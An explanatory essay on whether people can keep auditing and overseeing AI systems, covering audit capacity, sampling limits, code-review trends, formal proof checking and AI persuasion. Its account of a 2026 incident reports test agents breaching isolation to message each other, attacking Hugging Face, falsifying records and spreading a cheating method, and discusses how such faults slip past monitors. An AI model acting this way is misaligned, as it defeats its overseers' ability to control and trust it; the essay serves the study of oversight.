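# Audit capacity and the oversight of AI systems that may surpass people in influencing decisions

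## What it means to audit and to oversee an AI system

Oversight of an AI system means watching its work with the knowledge and authority to correct or stop it. An audit is a narrower task, in which someone examines a system, its records or its developer against a stated standard and reaches a finding. Governments and companies now give AI systems work that people used to do, including drafting plans and advice, and they often cite oversight and audits as the reason this is safe. Both safeguards work only to the extent that people can check what the system produces, understand it and judge it independently.

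For example, an official in a river district might have until Friday to decide on a flood-defence plan drafted by an AI adviser. The plan would raise some embankments, let some farmland flood and leave two villages as they are. The official can sign it, change it or send it back. Two years later, an auditor must report whether the advice was sound.

The official oversees the adviser if she can tell a bad plan from a good one and can refuse the bad one. The auditor compares the advice, and the data the adviser had at the time, with a written standard and reaches a finding, but he cannot stop anything. He can't judge the advice by how the plan turned out, because a reckless plan would look fine after two dry years and even a careful one can fail in a freak storm.

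Evaluation and monitoring differ from auditing and oversight. An evaluation tests what a system can do or tends to do. For example, before the district bought the adviser, a team might have run it on a hundred past floods with known outcomes. A good evaluation gives the official some evidence about this plan, but she still has to judge the plan herself. Monitoring is continuous observation, such as using software to compare the adviser's forecasts with the river gauges every hour. It amounts to oversight only if somebody looks at the comparison and has the power to act on it.

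Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a similar division of labour in a hospital where a program marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The radiologist who reads a scan with the program's help is its user. A senior radiologist audits the diagnoses, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift, the gradual change in a program's accuracy after its release. One person can hold more than one role, so a radiologist who overrides a wrong mark is, at that moment, an overseer as well as a user. The paper defines oversight as monitoring and intervening that someone has deliberately assigned. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms rarer or less severe, whatever the overseer's job title.

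Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, define the terms differently. They use "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or while a system runs, and "oversight" for review after the fact and for governance. They concede that the boundary is partly a choice, since one can describe a factory line with a human inspector as a machine plus an overseer or as a single system with a control inside it. The wider usage, in which oversight includes the power to step in, suits the official's case better. It also matches the EU's AI Act, which counts intervening and overriding among the overseer's abilities, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Under either usage, an overseer has to be able to detect failures, which is Manheim and Homewood's basic requirement.

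### What an audit can examine

The auditor of the flood plan could examine several different things, and finding no problems in one of them is little evidence that the others are sound.

Auditors can examine an AI system's outputs in bulk, which may reveal a pattern that no single output shows. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites the case of COMPAS, a program that scored the risk that defendants in the United States would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica audited the program and reported racial bias, which nobody could have found in one defendant's score.

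The auditor can also examine the model, the trained program that produces the outputs, by running tests on it. This is difficult in practice because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a conclusion accurate on the day of the audit may mislead within days or weeks. After two years, the version that drafted the flood plan may be gone. This is why Verma and colleagues treat auditability as a separate property. They consider a system auditable if it has the documents, data trails and logs that an independent examiner needs. A system can be auditable without being explainable. Even if nobody understood the adviser's inner workings, the district could keep its version number, inputs and logs for the auditor to examine.

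A third object of an audit is the developer's procedures. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its information security, how it makes safety decisions and the AI systems it uses only internally, since a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer. They call it an "abstraction error" when an auditor tests one component thoroughly and treats the result as a verdict on the whole. They also distinguish evaluation from verification, which means confirming that a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. An audit in their sense may include both. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) instead reserves "audit" for examinations of the technology and uses "assurance" for the combination of technology and process, partly because "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive.

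The most recent proposal is to audit the staff's understanding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that an independent party pick a piece of AI-assisted research and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral candidate, with no AI help available. Between them, the staff must know the design and the behaviour of the code thoroughly and be familiar with the results and their analysis. They need not explain the root causes of the model's behaviour beyond what the industry at large understands. This allowance is realistic, but it means that a team could meet every requirement and still be unable to explain why its model behaves as it does.

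The reason to audit people is that everything else an audit examines can be in order while nobody understands the work. Bodkin and colleagues give the example of ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, under which auditors check that management processes exist but not what the staff know.

### Approval as a training signal

Human judgement affects an AI system long before its advice reaches the official. A language model, the kind of program behind most current AI advisers, first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. To make the model useful, the developer then asks people to mark the better answer in each of many pairs. The developer uses these comparisons to train a second program, a reward model, which scores answers. The larger the gap between two answers' scores, the more likely a rater is to prefer the higher-scoring one. Finally, the developer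 adjusts the language model over many rounds so that its answers earn higher scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The score predicts raters' approval, so it measures quality only where that approval depends on quality. If raters prefer a confident flood forecast to an honest statement that the data are limited, training will make confident forecasts more common, even if nobody intended that.

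The same thing could happen after release. Developers often judge deployed systems by completed tasks, how often users reject an output, and other user behaviour. A tired official might sign a plan because its summary reads well, even if she would have withheld her signature after studying it closely. Mitchell and colleagues argue that if such signatures count as successes, later versions will drift towards confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, making the next official even less inclined to look closely. Her signature therefore authorises this plan and may also help shape the system that drafts the next one. Each step in this loop is plausible, but the loop is a hypothesis from a position paper, and the paper includes no measurement of the whole cycle in a working system. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that some feedback now comes from other AI systems instead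 of people, a shift they think further weakens human correction.

Training on approval is also one reason to expect AI systems to be good at persuading people. An AI system surpasses people in influencing decisions when it is better than skilled people at changing what decision-makers choose. Suppose an experienced human adviser and the AI adviser each argue for the same embankments before comparable groups of officials. If the AI adviser persuades clearly more officials, it surpasses the human adviser at influencing this kind of decision.

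This definition is narrow and should stay that way. A system can meet it without being better than people at everything, or even at the subject under discussion; the adviser may forecast floods less well than a competent hydrologist. The system need not deceive anyone either, since good reasons also change people's choices. Because a system could meet the definition and be mediocre at most other work, evidence that AI systems still fail at many tasks does not show that they do not meet it.

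### Three senses of "infeasible"

Someone who says that people cannot feasibly check AI work may mean one of three very different things: that checking is impossible in principle, that it is impossible in the time available, or that it would cost more than anyone will pay.

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) presents an argument that people might be unable, even in principle, to audit a superintelligent agent, meaning one whose abilities substantially exceed those of any human across a broad range of fields. A diligent reader can follow even a difficult 200-page opinion by a judge, because judge and reader have the same kind of mind. A superintelligent agent might reach its decisions by operations that no human mind can perform, and then full access to its reasoning would not help. People could confine the agent to reasoning they can follow, but they would then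 lose the advantage they wanted it for.

Even if this is right, the argument is narrower than it may seem. It applies only to an agent that is superhuman by definition, not to a flood adviser that is merely fast. It also concerns following the reasoning, and people can sometimes check a result without knowing how anyone reached it. For example, anybody can confirm the factors of a large number by multiplying them. It is unclear how much important work people can check without following the reasoning, and they can check only parts of a flood plan that way. Manheim and Homewood are more guarded about impossibility. They report that some researchers think robust control of advanced AI is fundamentally impossible, but they think it remains far from clear whether anyone can achieve it.

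A more familiar problem is that oversight can be impossible in the time available. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a car's fuel-injection system works too quickly for a person to supervise each movement, so engineers set its limits in advance. AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, raise the same difficulty and behave far less predictably. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action once the chains of actions grow long, and it recommends human decisions at points chosen by how risky and reversible the action is. Whether an overseer has enough time therefore depends on what she has to check. The official cannot retrace every calculation by Friday, but she may well manage to examine the three assumptions on which the two villages depend, if she can identify them.

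Cost can also discourage a thorough check, even when one is possible and there is time for it. The district could hire engineers to redo the whole plan by hand, but it would then be paying for the work it bought the adviser to avoid, so it has the least reason to buy the most thorough check. Mitchell and colleagues similarly argue that thoroughly testing agents that act in many steps costs so much more than testing single answers that most organisations using agents cannot afford reliable coverage. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper, but they also expect some costs to always remain and the price to rise with the degree of confidence an audit has to deliver.

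The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A budget or a legal duty can deal with cost, and a later deadline or a slower system can deal with time. None of these helps if the checkers could not judge the work even with unlimited time. Manheim and Homewood similarly observe that human reviewers miss errors either because they slip or because they lack the understanding to recognise them. Further review helps with slips, but not with errors that none of the reviewers could have recognised. The evidence that checking is expensive is much better than the evidence that it is impossible, and it is easy to mistake the first for the second.

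### The argument against relying on unaided oversight

The case for doubting that people can go on overseeing AI systems by themselves has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI work grows faster than audit capacity, the amount of such work that available auditors can check competently in a given time.
2. Some of this work passes beyond what the checkers can judge.
3. The systems shape the judgement of the people who check them.
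4. So unaided human oversight becomes nominal.

Oversight is nominal when the overseer still holds the role and signs off on decisions but no longer affects what happens. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists what a reviewer needs for approval to be more than "largely formal": evidence a person can use, enough time to weigh it, the authority to intervene and a way to change what happens next. Gaube and colleagues describe oversight that becomes symbolic and creates an illusion of control. Bodkin and colleagues go further and call approval without comprehension meaningless.

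The conclusion is about unaided people, so it does not rule out that people could keep up with the help of other AI systems, automatic checks or firm limits on what a system may do without permission. The three premises also need not all hold for the same piece of work. A plan that any engineer could assess still goes unchecked if ten thousand like it arrive in a week, and a single plan may be too difficult for anyone in the organization to assess, even if they have no other work. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of AI work is in danger of overwhelming human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand.

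Too much work leaves the official without enough time, and work she cannot understand leaves her without usable evidence. Influence, the third premise, need not deprive her of anything on the reviewer's list. She could have the evidence, a free month, full authority and a working veto, and still approve the plan because the adviser had led her to want it.

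## Audit capacity: how much work can be checked

Whether AI work outgrows the people who check it is partly a matter of arithmetic. Audit capacity is the product of three numbers. Dividing it by the amount of work produced gives coverage, the share of the work that can get a competent check:

capacity = auditors × hours per auditor × items competently checked per hour

coverage = capacity ÷ output

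Suppose the river district shares three engineers with its neighbours. Each can spend 100 hours a month on flood plans, and a competent check takes five hours, so together they can check 60 plans a month. If the region's AI advisers draft 80 plans a month, coverage is 75%, but it falls to 10% if they draft 600, even though the engineers work as hard and as carefully as before.

Only competent checks count toward audit capacity. If an engineer signed fifty plans an hour, the office's records would show full coverage even though she had checked nothing. Counting approvals therefore tends to overstate capacity, probably most when checkers are busiest.

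### What money can raise quickly

Output responds to money fastest, because anyone who wants more AI work can pay for more computing and run more copies of a model, without recruiting or training each one. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine copies of Claude, Anthropic's model, spent a combined 800 hours on a safety research problem at a cost of about $18,000, or about $22.50 an hour.

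An employer can get more hours of checking within days by paying overtime or taking engineers off other jobs, but those people can only work so many hours. It can hire more auditors while qualified people are available. After that, the number of auditors grows only as fast as new ones can be trained. Bodkin and colleagues want the auditors of AI research to be as well qualified as the specialists they examine, and to have the same kind of induction as new technical employees. Governments have a similar difficulty. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that governments currently struggle to provide the deep technical expertise and costly institutions needed to govern agents.

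The number of items an auditor will be able to check in an hour is harder to predict. Good records and search tools help her find the right document, but they help less when she has to read it and judge whether it is correct. The skill of judging correctness could even become scarcer. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), who found that developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse at understanding its concepts, reading code and finding bugs.

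Coverage could plausibly fall because more spending raises output faster than it raises any of the three factors in human capacity. But spending can also expand checking by other AI systems about as fast as it expands output, and one recent investigation relied heavily on such checking.

### Three investigators and 70,000 messages

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack. Three outsiders then examined what the agents had done and why: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked for METR on contract. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning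 and collaboration* (2026) explains their methods in detail.

The agents left more than 70,000 messages and files. At one minute per item, reading them all would take the three investigators about 390 hours each. They had six days on OpenAI's premises, spread over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. If they had each read for twelve hours a day, they would have read about 13,000 items, less than 20% of the total. One minute per item is also too low an estimate, because some 6,000 of the items were whole files and METR found the messages hard to interpret without a lot of surrounding context.

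The messages were the smaller part of the material. OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. Many were several million tokens long. A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. If each transcript had one million tokens, a cautious assumption, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read one and about 65,000 hours, or more than thirty working years, to read them all.

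So AI agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly released OpenAI model, did most of the reading. They searched the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour, sorted messages and wrote up what they found. METR estimates that this used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators read many of the messages themselves, along with selected passages from the transcripts. AI agents picked out most of those passages, OpenAI researchers pointed out some, and the team chose others at random. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

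This shifted the shortage to the investigators' reading time. Their AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators had no time to read much of what several searches returned, including the one on how the attacking agents organised themselves into teams. Between the first visit and the third, OpenAI raised the amount of text that the team's AI agents could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute, while the number of investigators stayed at three.

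METR expects its AI agents made errors that nobody has caught. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the team did not notice for some time. METR also thinks a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible in the same time without AI.

The case is better evidence of a shortage of time than of a more permanent limit, because somebody chose the six days. Three people working ordinary weeks could read the 70,000 messages in about ten weeks. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months. But no plausible extension would let three people read all the transcripts, and an overseer who wants to stop an attack can't wait ten weeks. The agents sent their messages over about five days, at an average of nine or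 ten a minute. At a minute per message, reading them as they arrived would have required about ten people on duty at all times.

### Code review in open-source projects

One extraordinary incident cannot show a trend. Bodkin and colleagues looked for a trend in code review, where a programmer reads a colleague's proposed change before it joins the main program. Their data come from GitHub, a site where developers publish code, and cover 224 organisations that work on AI, with 54,000 to 162,000 accepted changes a quarter. They compared the first three months of 2024, when their methods detected no AI-written changes, with the nine months from October 2025 to June 2026.

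They divided the changes into those with visible signs of AI use, those without, and those from 42 "fleet" accounts, which each had at least 300 changes accepted in a single quarter, usually with the help of automation. The comment rates below cover only changes that another person reviewed.

| Type of change | Reviewed by another person, January 2024 | Reviewed by another person, June 2026 | Comments per thousand lines, January 2024 | Comments per thousand lines, June 2026 |
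|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | 77% | 79% | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Detected AI use | none found | 71% | none found | 1.4 |
| Fleet accounts | 44% | 20% | 1.9 | 0.8 |

People kept up surprisingly well by the simplest measure. The number of accepted changes roughly tripled, partly because the later data include more projects, and people still reviewed about four in five of the changes that showed no AI use. They reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted changes, but this seems to come from projects with very many changes. The difference disappears when the researchers weight each project by its number of regular contributors.

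Much of the steep fall in the review rate for fleet accounts comes from projects that were not active throughout. In the projects that were, the rate fell from about 50% to a median of about 40%. The researchers defined fleet accounts by volume alone and did not establish whether AI wrote their code. Still, these accounts, which people review least, produced 15% of accepted changes by the spring of 2026, up from 5% in early 2024.

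The larger change was in how much reviewers wrote. Comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the early 2024 rate for changes without detected AI use, and AI-assisted changes received comments at 36% of that rate. The monthly figures imply about 17,000 comments on 4 million reviewed lines in January 2024, and about 38,000 comments on 22 million lines in June 2026. Comments and reviewed lines both increased partly because the later month covers more projects, but the comment rate fell by a similar proportion in the projects that were active throughout.

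This is consistent with falling coverage, but comments are a rough measure of attention. A reviewer may read carefully and have nothing to say. The line counts include automatically generated files that people may not need to read, and automatic reviewers may now handle small points that people used to raise. Bodkin and colleagues call the decline only "suggestive" of reduced attention.

It is also unclear whether the leading laboratories resemble these projects. The researchers detected AI use in 17% of the changes people submitted by the spring of 2026. That is a minimum, because many tools leave no trace, but it is far below the share the laboratories report for themselves. Bodkin and colleagues note that open-source work differs from the laboratories' private research in several ways, including incentives to hide AI contributions. Review inside a laboratory could be better, because the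 company pays people to do it, or worse, because AI writes much more of the code.

### The developers' own figures

Nearly all the numbers on AI work inside the laboratories are self-reported. Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each state that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* gives a higher figure, perhaps because it counts something different.

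The total amount of code to review depends on how much people still write as well as on AI's share. If AI wrote 80% of Anthropic's code and staff wrote as much as they used to, there would be five times as much code in total. If staff wrote half as much as they used to, there would be two and a half times as much. Reviewers would have more to read in either case, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

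Anthropic also rates how much AI contributes to its research and development. It says that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of this work, meaning it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised, corrected it and approved the result. As Bodkin and colleagues point out, a person can do all three without understanding the work.

Figures on how many agents run at once are much vaguer. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, has published a scale of AI adoption. At its fourth step, hundreds to thousands of agents run at once, AI starts most of them, and people step in only in exceptional cases. He places Anthropic at the third step and "pushing toward 4". METR writes that the July experiments launched tens of thousands of agents, though not necessarily all at once. It depended on OpenAI for its data.

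These figures measure output, the denominator of the coverage fraction, and data for the numerator are mostly missing. Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading laboratory that publishes a measure of how well its staff understand what the agents produce. There are only remarks by individuals, such as the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. Nobody outside the laboratories can therefore calculate their coverage. Output has very probably grown faster than careful human reading, but there is little evidence of how much that reading has changed.

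### How far a sample goes

Low coverage would matter less if a small sample could tell an auditor enough, and often it can. Suppose a fraction f of all items are faulty and the auditor checks n items at random. The chance that any one item is sound is 1 − f, so the chance that all n are sound is (1 − f) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one fault is whatever remains, 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If the auditor wants this chance to be at least c, she needs

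n = ln(1 − c) ÷ ln(1 − f)

items, rounded up, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 90% chance of finding a fault when one item in twenty is faulty, that is ln(0.1) ÷ ln(0.95), or 45 items.

The formula does not include total output. A random sample of 45 flood plans works as well for a region that produces a million plans as for one that produces a thousand. Growth in output therefore does not make a common fault harder to find, even if the share of plans checked falls towards zero.

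On its second visit, METR used a random sample to check how much of the relevant activity its roughly 285 transcripts covered. The investigators took 100 of 70,000 messages at random, and AI agents searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the search found the agent behind only three of these, which showed that most of the evidence was missing. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample, estimated that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity, and then supplied a much fuller set. When a new sample of 100 messages was tested, 93 could be traced to a specific action.

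However, the formula gives the number of items an auditor must check to find one fault, not all of them. If she checks 45 plans and finds nothing wrong, she can be fairly confident that fewer than one in twenty is faulty. In a body of 70,000 items, almost 3,500 could still be faulty.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every fault she looks at. If she recognises only one in five, the rate of faults she can see falls to a fifth of the true rate, and the sample has to grow to match. These are the sample sizes for a 90% chance of finding at least one fault:

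| True fault rate | Auditor recognises every fault | Auditor recognises one fault in five |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 9 | 45 |
| 10% | 22 | 114 |
| 5% | 45 | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | about 11,500 |

The last column is optimistic because it assumes that each miss is independent of the others. A larger sample will not help if the auditor cannot recognise a kind of fault. In a similar case, METR found that agents had falsified small parts of the record in about 7% of the transcripts. At that rate, a random sample of 32 transcripts has a 90% chance of including at least one such case, so a few dozen would have been enough for a reader who knew what to look for. But an earlier search for deception had not found the falsified records, and even the search designed to find them missed several.

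Finally, the formula assumes that faults are independent, meaning that a fault in one item doesn't change the chance of a fault in another. Bodkin and colleagues make the same assumption when they calculate how many of their proposed examinations of staff a laboratory would need. If a quarter of the work would fail, 17 examinations chosen at random give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure.

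### The comparison with financial auditing

Nobody audits everything, and it would be odd to demand it only of AI. Financial auditors sample invoices rather than reading every one, test the controls meant to catch errors, and concentrate on what is material, meaning anything large enough to change the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. They offer reasonable assurance, not certainty. On this view, coverage normally falls as an activity matures, and the sensible response is to sample better.

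This seems right for common faults. If an adviser often misreads river gauges, a regional office can discover the problem by checking a few dozen plans a month, however many plans there are. The comparison works less well for faults that are rare and severe.

If one item in a thousand is faulty, the auditor needs to check about 2,300 items. At five hours per flood plan, that would take 11,500 hours, but the three engineers have 3,600 hours a year between them. If only one item among 70,000 is disastrous, a sample of 2,300 has about a 3% chance of including it. The chance of catching a particular fault is the coverage multiplied by the chance that the auditor recognises the fault on sight, so coverage matters again for the faults people most want to prevent.

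Financial auditors avoid leaving severe errors to chance by checking all the largest payments and sampling the rest. They can do this because they know the amount of each payment before they examine it. AI work has no comparable measure of what matters most. The size of a code change, for example, is a poor guide, because changing one line can switch off a safety check, while ten thousand new lines may do nothing important.

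Concentrating on the most important work might still help. When METR weighted the agents' messages by how much each had changed the behaviour of the agents that read it, a small share of the messages accounted for most of the total weight. But the weights came from AI agents that had already gone through the transcripts, so a person or an automated reader had to look at everything before people knew what deserved their attention. An organisation can avoid part of this problem by deciding in advance where a severe fault could do harm, as the official does when she picks out her three assumptions, but it has to choose the right places.

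Faults that many copies of one model share are in one way easier to audit than the mistakes of human clerks, which differ from clerk to clerk. If every copy of the adviser misreads the same kind of gauge, auditors who find the fault in one copy know that the others have it too, and one repair may fix them all. Financial auditors already deal with something similar. An error in accounting software can misstate every invoice, so they test the software as well as the invoices.

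Shared faults can also make a sample look larger than it is. Suppose the adviser drafts plans in batches, and in one batch out of twenty, every plan is wrong because the adviser started from bad data. If the auditor takes 15 plans from each of three batches, she has checked 45 plans but only three independent cases. Her chance of finding the fault is 14%, not the 90% that the formula gives for 45 independent plans. She can correct this by drawing each plan at random from the whole output, if she has access to all of it and knows how it was grouped.

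Random selection cannot reveal a fault that has not yet appeared. All the copies of the adviser may plan well in ordinary years but make the same mistake in a kind of storm that none of them has encountered. Every plan the auditor sampled would then look sound, and when the storm came, every district that used the adviser would be in trouble at once. A hundred independent engineers would also make errors, but in different places and different years.

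Communication between agents further weakens the assumption of independence, because what one agent learns can change what the others do. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents in OpenAI's test had developed a method of cheating that applied to every task within four hours. An auditor who randomly sampled their work from the first hour would have learned little about how the same agents behaved a day later.

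## Judging work that the judge could not have done

Sampling can stretch an auditor's time, but only if she recognises a fault when she sees one. Premise 2 is that some AI work is beyond what its checkers can judge. The usual reply, that checking is easier than doing, is right about some kinds of work and badly wrong about others. A passenger who cannot fly a plane still notices when it lands in the wrong city, and if most work were like that, a weak overseer could supervise a much stronger system.

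### What makes work easy to check

A reader can check a completed sudoku in a few minutes, even if the solver needed an hour. The reader confirms that each of the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9, and that nobody has altered the printed clues. Computer scientists use the name NP for yes-or-no problems in which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", where "quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Most computer scientists think that some of these problems take vastly longer to solve than to check, although nobody has proved it.

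A claim that a very large grid has no solution is harder to check than a solution, because there is no finished grid to inspect and nobody knows a short form of evidence that would settle every such case. Recommendations often include a similar claim that no better option exists.

A machine-checked proof is nearly as easy to check as a sudoku, although it can be much longer. Mathematicians write out every step in a formal language such as Lean, and a program confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. People still have to check that the theorem in the code is the one they care about and that the proof uses no extra assumptions, but this takes much less time than reading the proof.

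Readers of a research paper have less evidence to judge it by. They can recompute the statistics, but they can't see experiments that the researchers ran and left out. They also disagree about whether a correct result is worth publishing. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice gave the same submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

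A ten-year economic plan is even harder to judge. People disagree about what it should achieve, and the results take a decade to arrive. Nobody can then rerun the decade without the plan to compare the results. Checkers also can't simply divide the plan among themselves, because the chapters on tax and trade may each look sound but rely on incompatible forecasts.

| Work | Clear standard | Feedback | Separable steps | Room for hidden omissions |
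|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed sudoku | The rules | Minutes | 27 groups | None |
| Machine-checked proof | The theorem, once people agree on its wording | Hours or days | Every step | None in the argument, some in the credit to earlier work |
| Research paper | Partial | Months or years | Some | Failed experiments, earlier work |
| Ten-year economic plan | Disputed | Up to ten years | Few | Rejected alternatives, unmentioned risks |

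Omissions are probably the most troublesome of these, because someone who checks a document line by line sees only what is there. To notice a missing alternative, she has to think of it herself, which means doing part of the work rather than checking it.

### Mathematics with and without a formal check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts. An unreleased model had worked on about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough, in 372 groups. About 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). A company representative quoted by Retraction Watch said that OpenAI had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

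Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts and revised fourteen others, correcting proofs, hypotheses and citations. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the withdrawn manuscripts and a construction on which the other two relied. A reader who finds the conclusion of a prose proof plausible may skim the step that contains such an error, but a complete Lean proof would expose it because the next line would not follow. The seventeen manuscripts are about 2% of the total, but they include only those with errors noticed almost immediately, so the true share of faulty manuscripts could be much higher.

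Six weeks later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a far larger formal proof. It proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean code. Someone reading one line a second for eight hours a day would need about 590 days to read it. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the communities that maintain Lean and its main library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day after its release. Several independently written checkers had accepted it. All 175,187 modules compiled without errors, according to the Russian-language report *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), though some additional checks were still running on 22 November.

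None of this required anyone to understand the proof. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains that people had to judge only the statement of the problem and the proof's assumptions. This is a very strong counterexample to premise 2.

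Formal checking cannot test whether a paper credits earlier work or describes past progress accurately. In August OpenAI announced ten results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all of which its model had formalised in Lean. Scientific American reports that, according to experts, two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. OpenAI had claimed that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. People who knew the literature had to find the omission by going through a paper of nearly 250 pages.

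### Work that needs judgement

Most AI research has no equivalent of Lean, so Kirgis and colleagues used reviewers who already knew the subject well. They gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote those papers had spent months on the same questions, and they reviewed the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

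The reviewers rejected both agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, and were confident or certain of their verdicts. The agents did all the engineering without human help but were much worse at deciding what evidence would answer the question. They tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and used less than half of the model budget.

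The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds and identified many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This supports the idea that checking is easier than doing, since AI systems could find faults in research that they could not fix.

The experiment is weaker evidence about judges who could not have done the work, because these judges had already done it. The sample was also very small, at two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the text. But a second run on one of the questions, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

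METR found a similar division on a broader set of tasks. For its 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), it tested publicly available models on work relevant to AI research, including much longer and more open-ended tasks than it had used before. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, reports that some abilities kept improving exponentially while models remained weaker at judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, so the weakness affects judging work as well as producing it.

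A plausible reason for this pattern is that reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A computer can supply the score by running tests on code or checking a proof in Lean, so developers can train on a great many attempts without paying anyone to judge them. If this is the main cause, AI systems will tend to overtake people first where checking is easiest to automate, which would help overseers, at least for a while.

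However, an automatic check may measure less than people want. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 study using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems where a model's code counts as correct if it passes the tests. The projects' maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing changes. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues more broadly that benchmarks favour tidy tasks because a program has to be able to mark them. He estimates that models reach 80% reliability on OpenAI's internal research tasks only when the tasks take people about 16 minutes, roughly a thirty-third of the length the benchmarks would suggest. This estimate is less certain than it looks because he had to adjust OpenAI's data to get it.

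Ease of checking is probably one of several influences on how well agents do a task. OpenAI estimates that agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports success by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users, even though engineers can test much of that code automatically. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* tested whether simple properties of tasks explain where agents do best and found little or no support for any hypothesis, though its author mostly attributes this to the limits of the data and the method.

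Kinniment and colleagues also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes about half the time. When a model succeeds at nearly every task in the test set, the estimate depends on a handful of difficult ones. Understanding AI points out that METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Longer tasks would help, but somebody has to complete them or estimate how long they would take, and open-ended tasks need an expert to mark every attempt. The evaluators whom others rely on to measure the capability gap therefore face the same difficulty as the overseers.

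### Experts, non-experts and sandwiching

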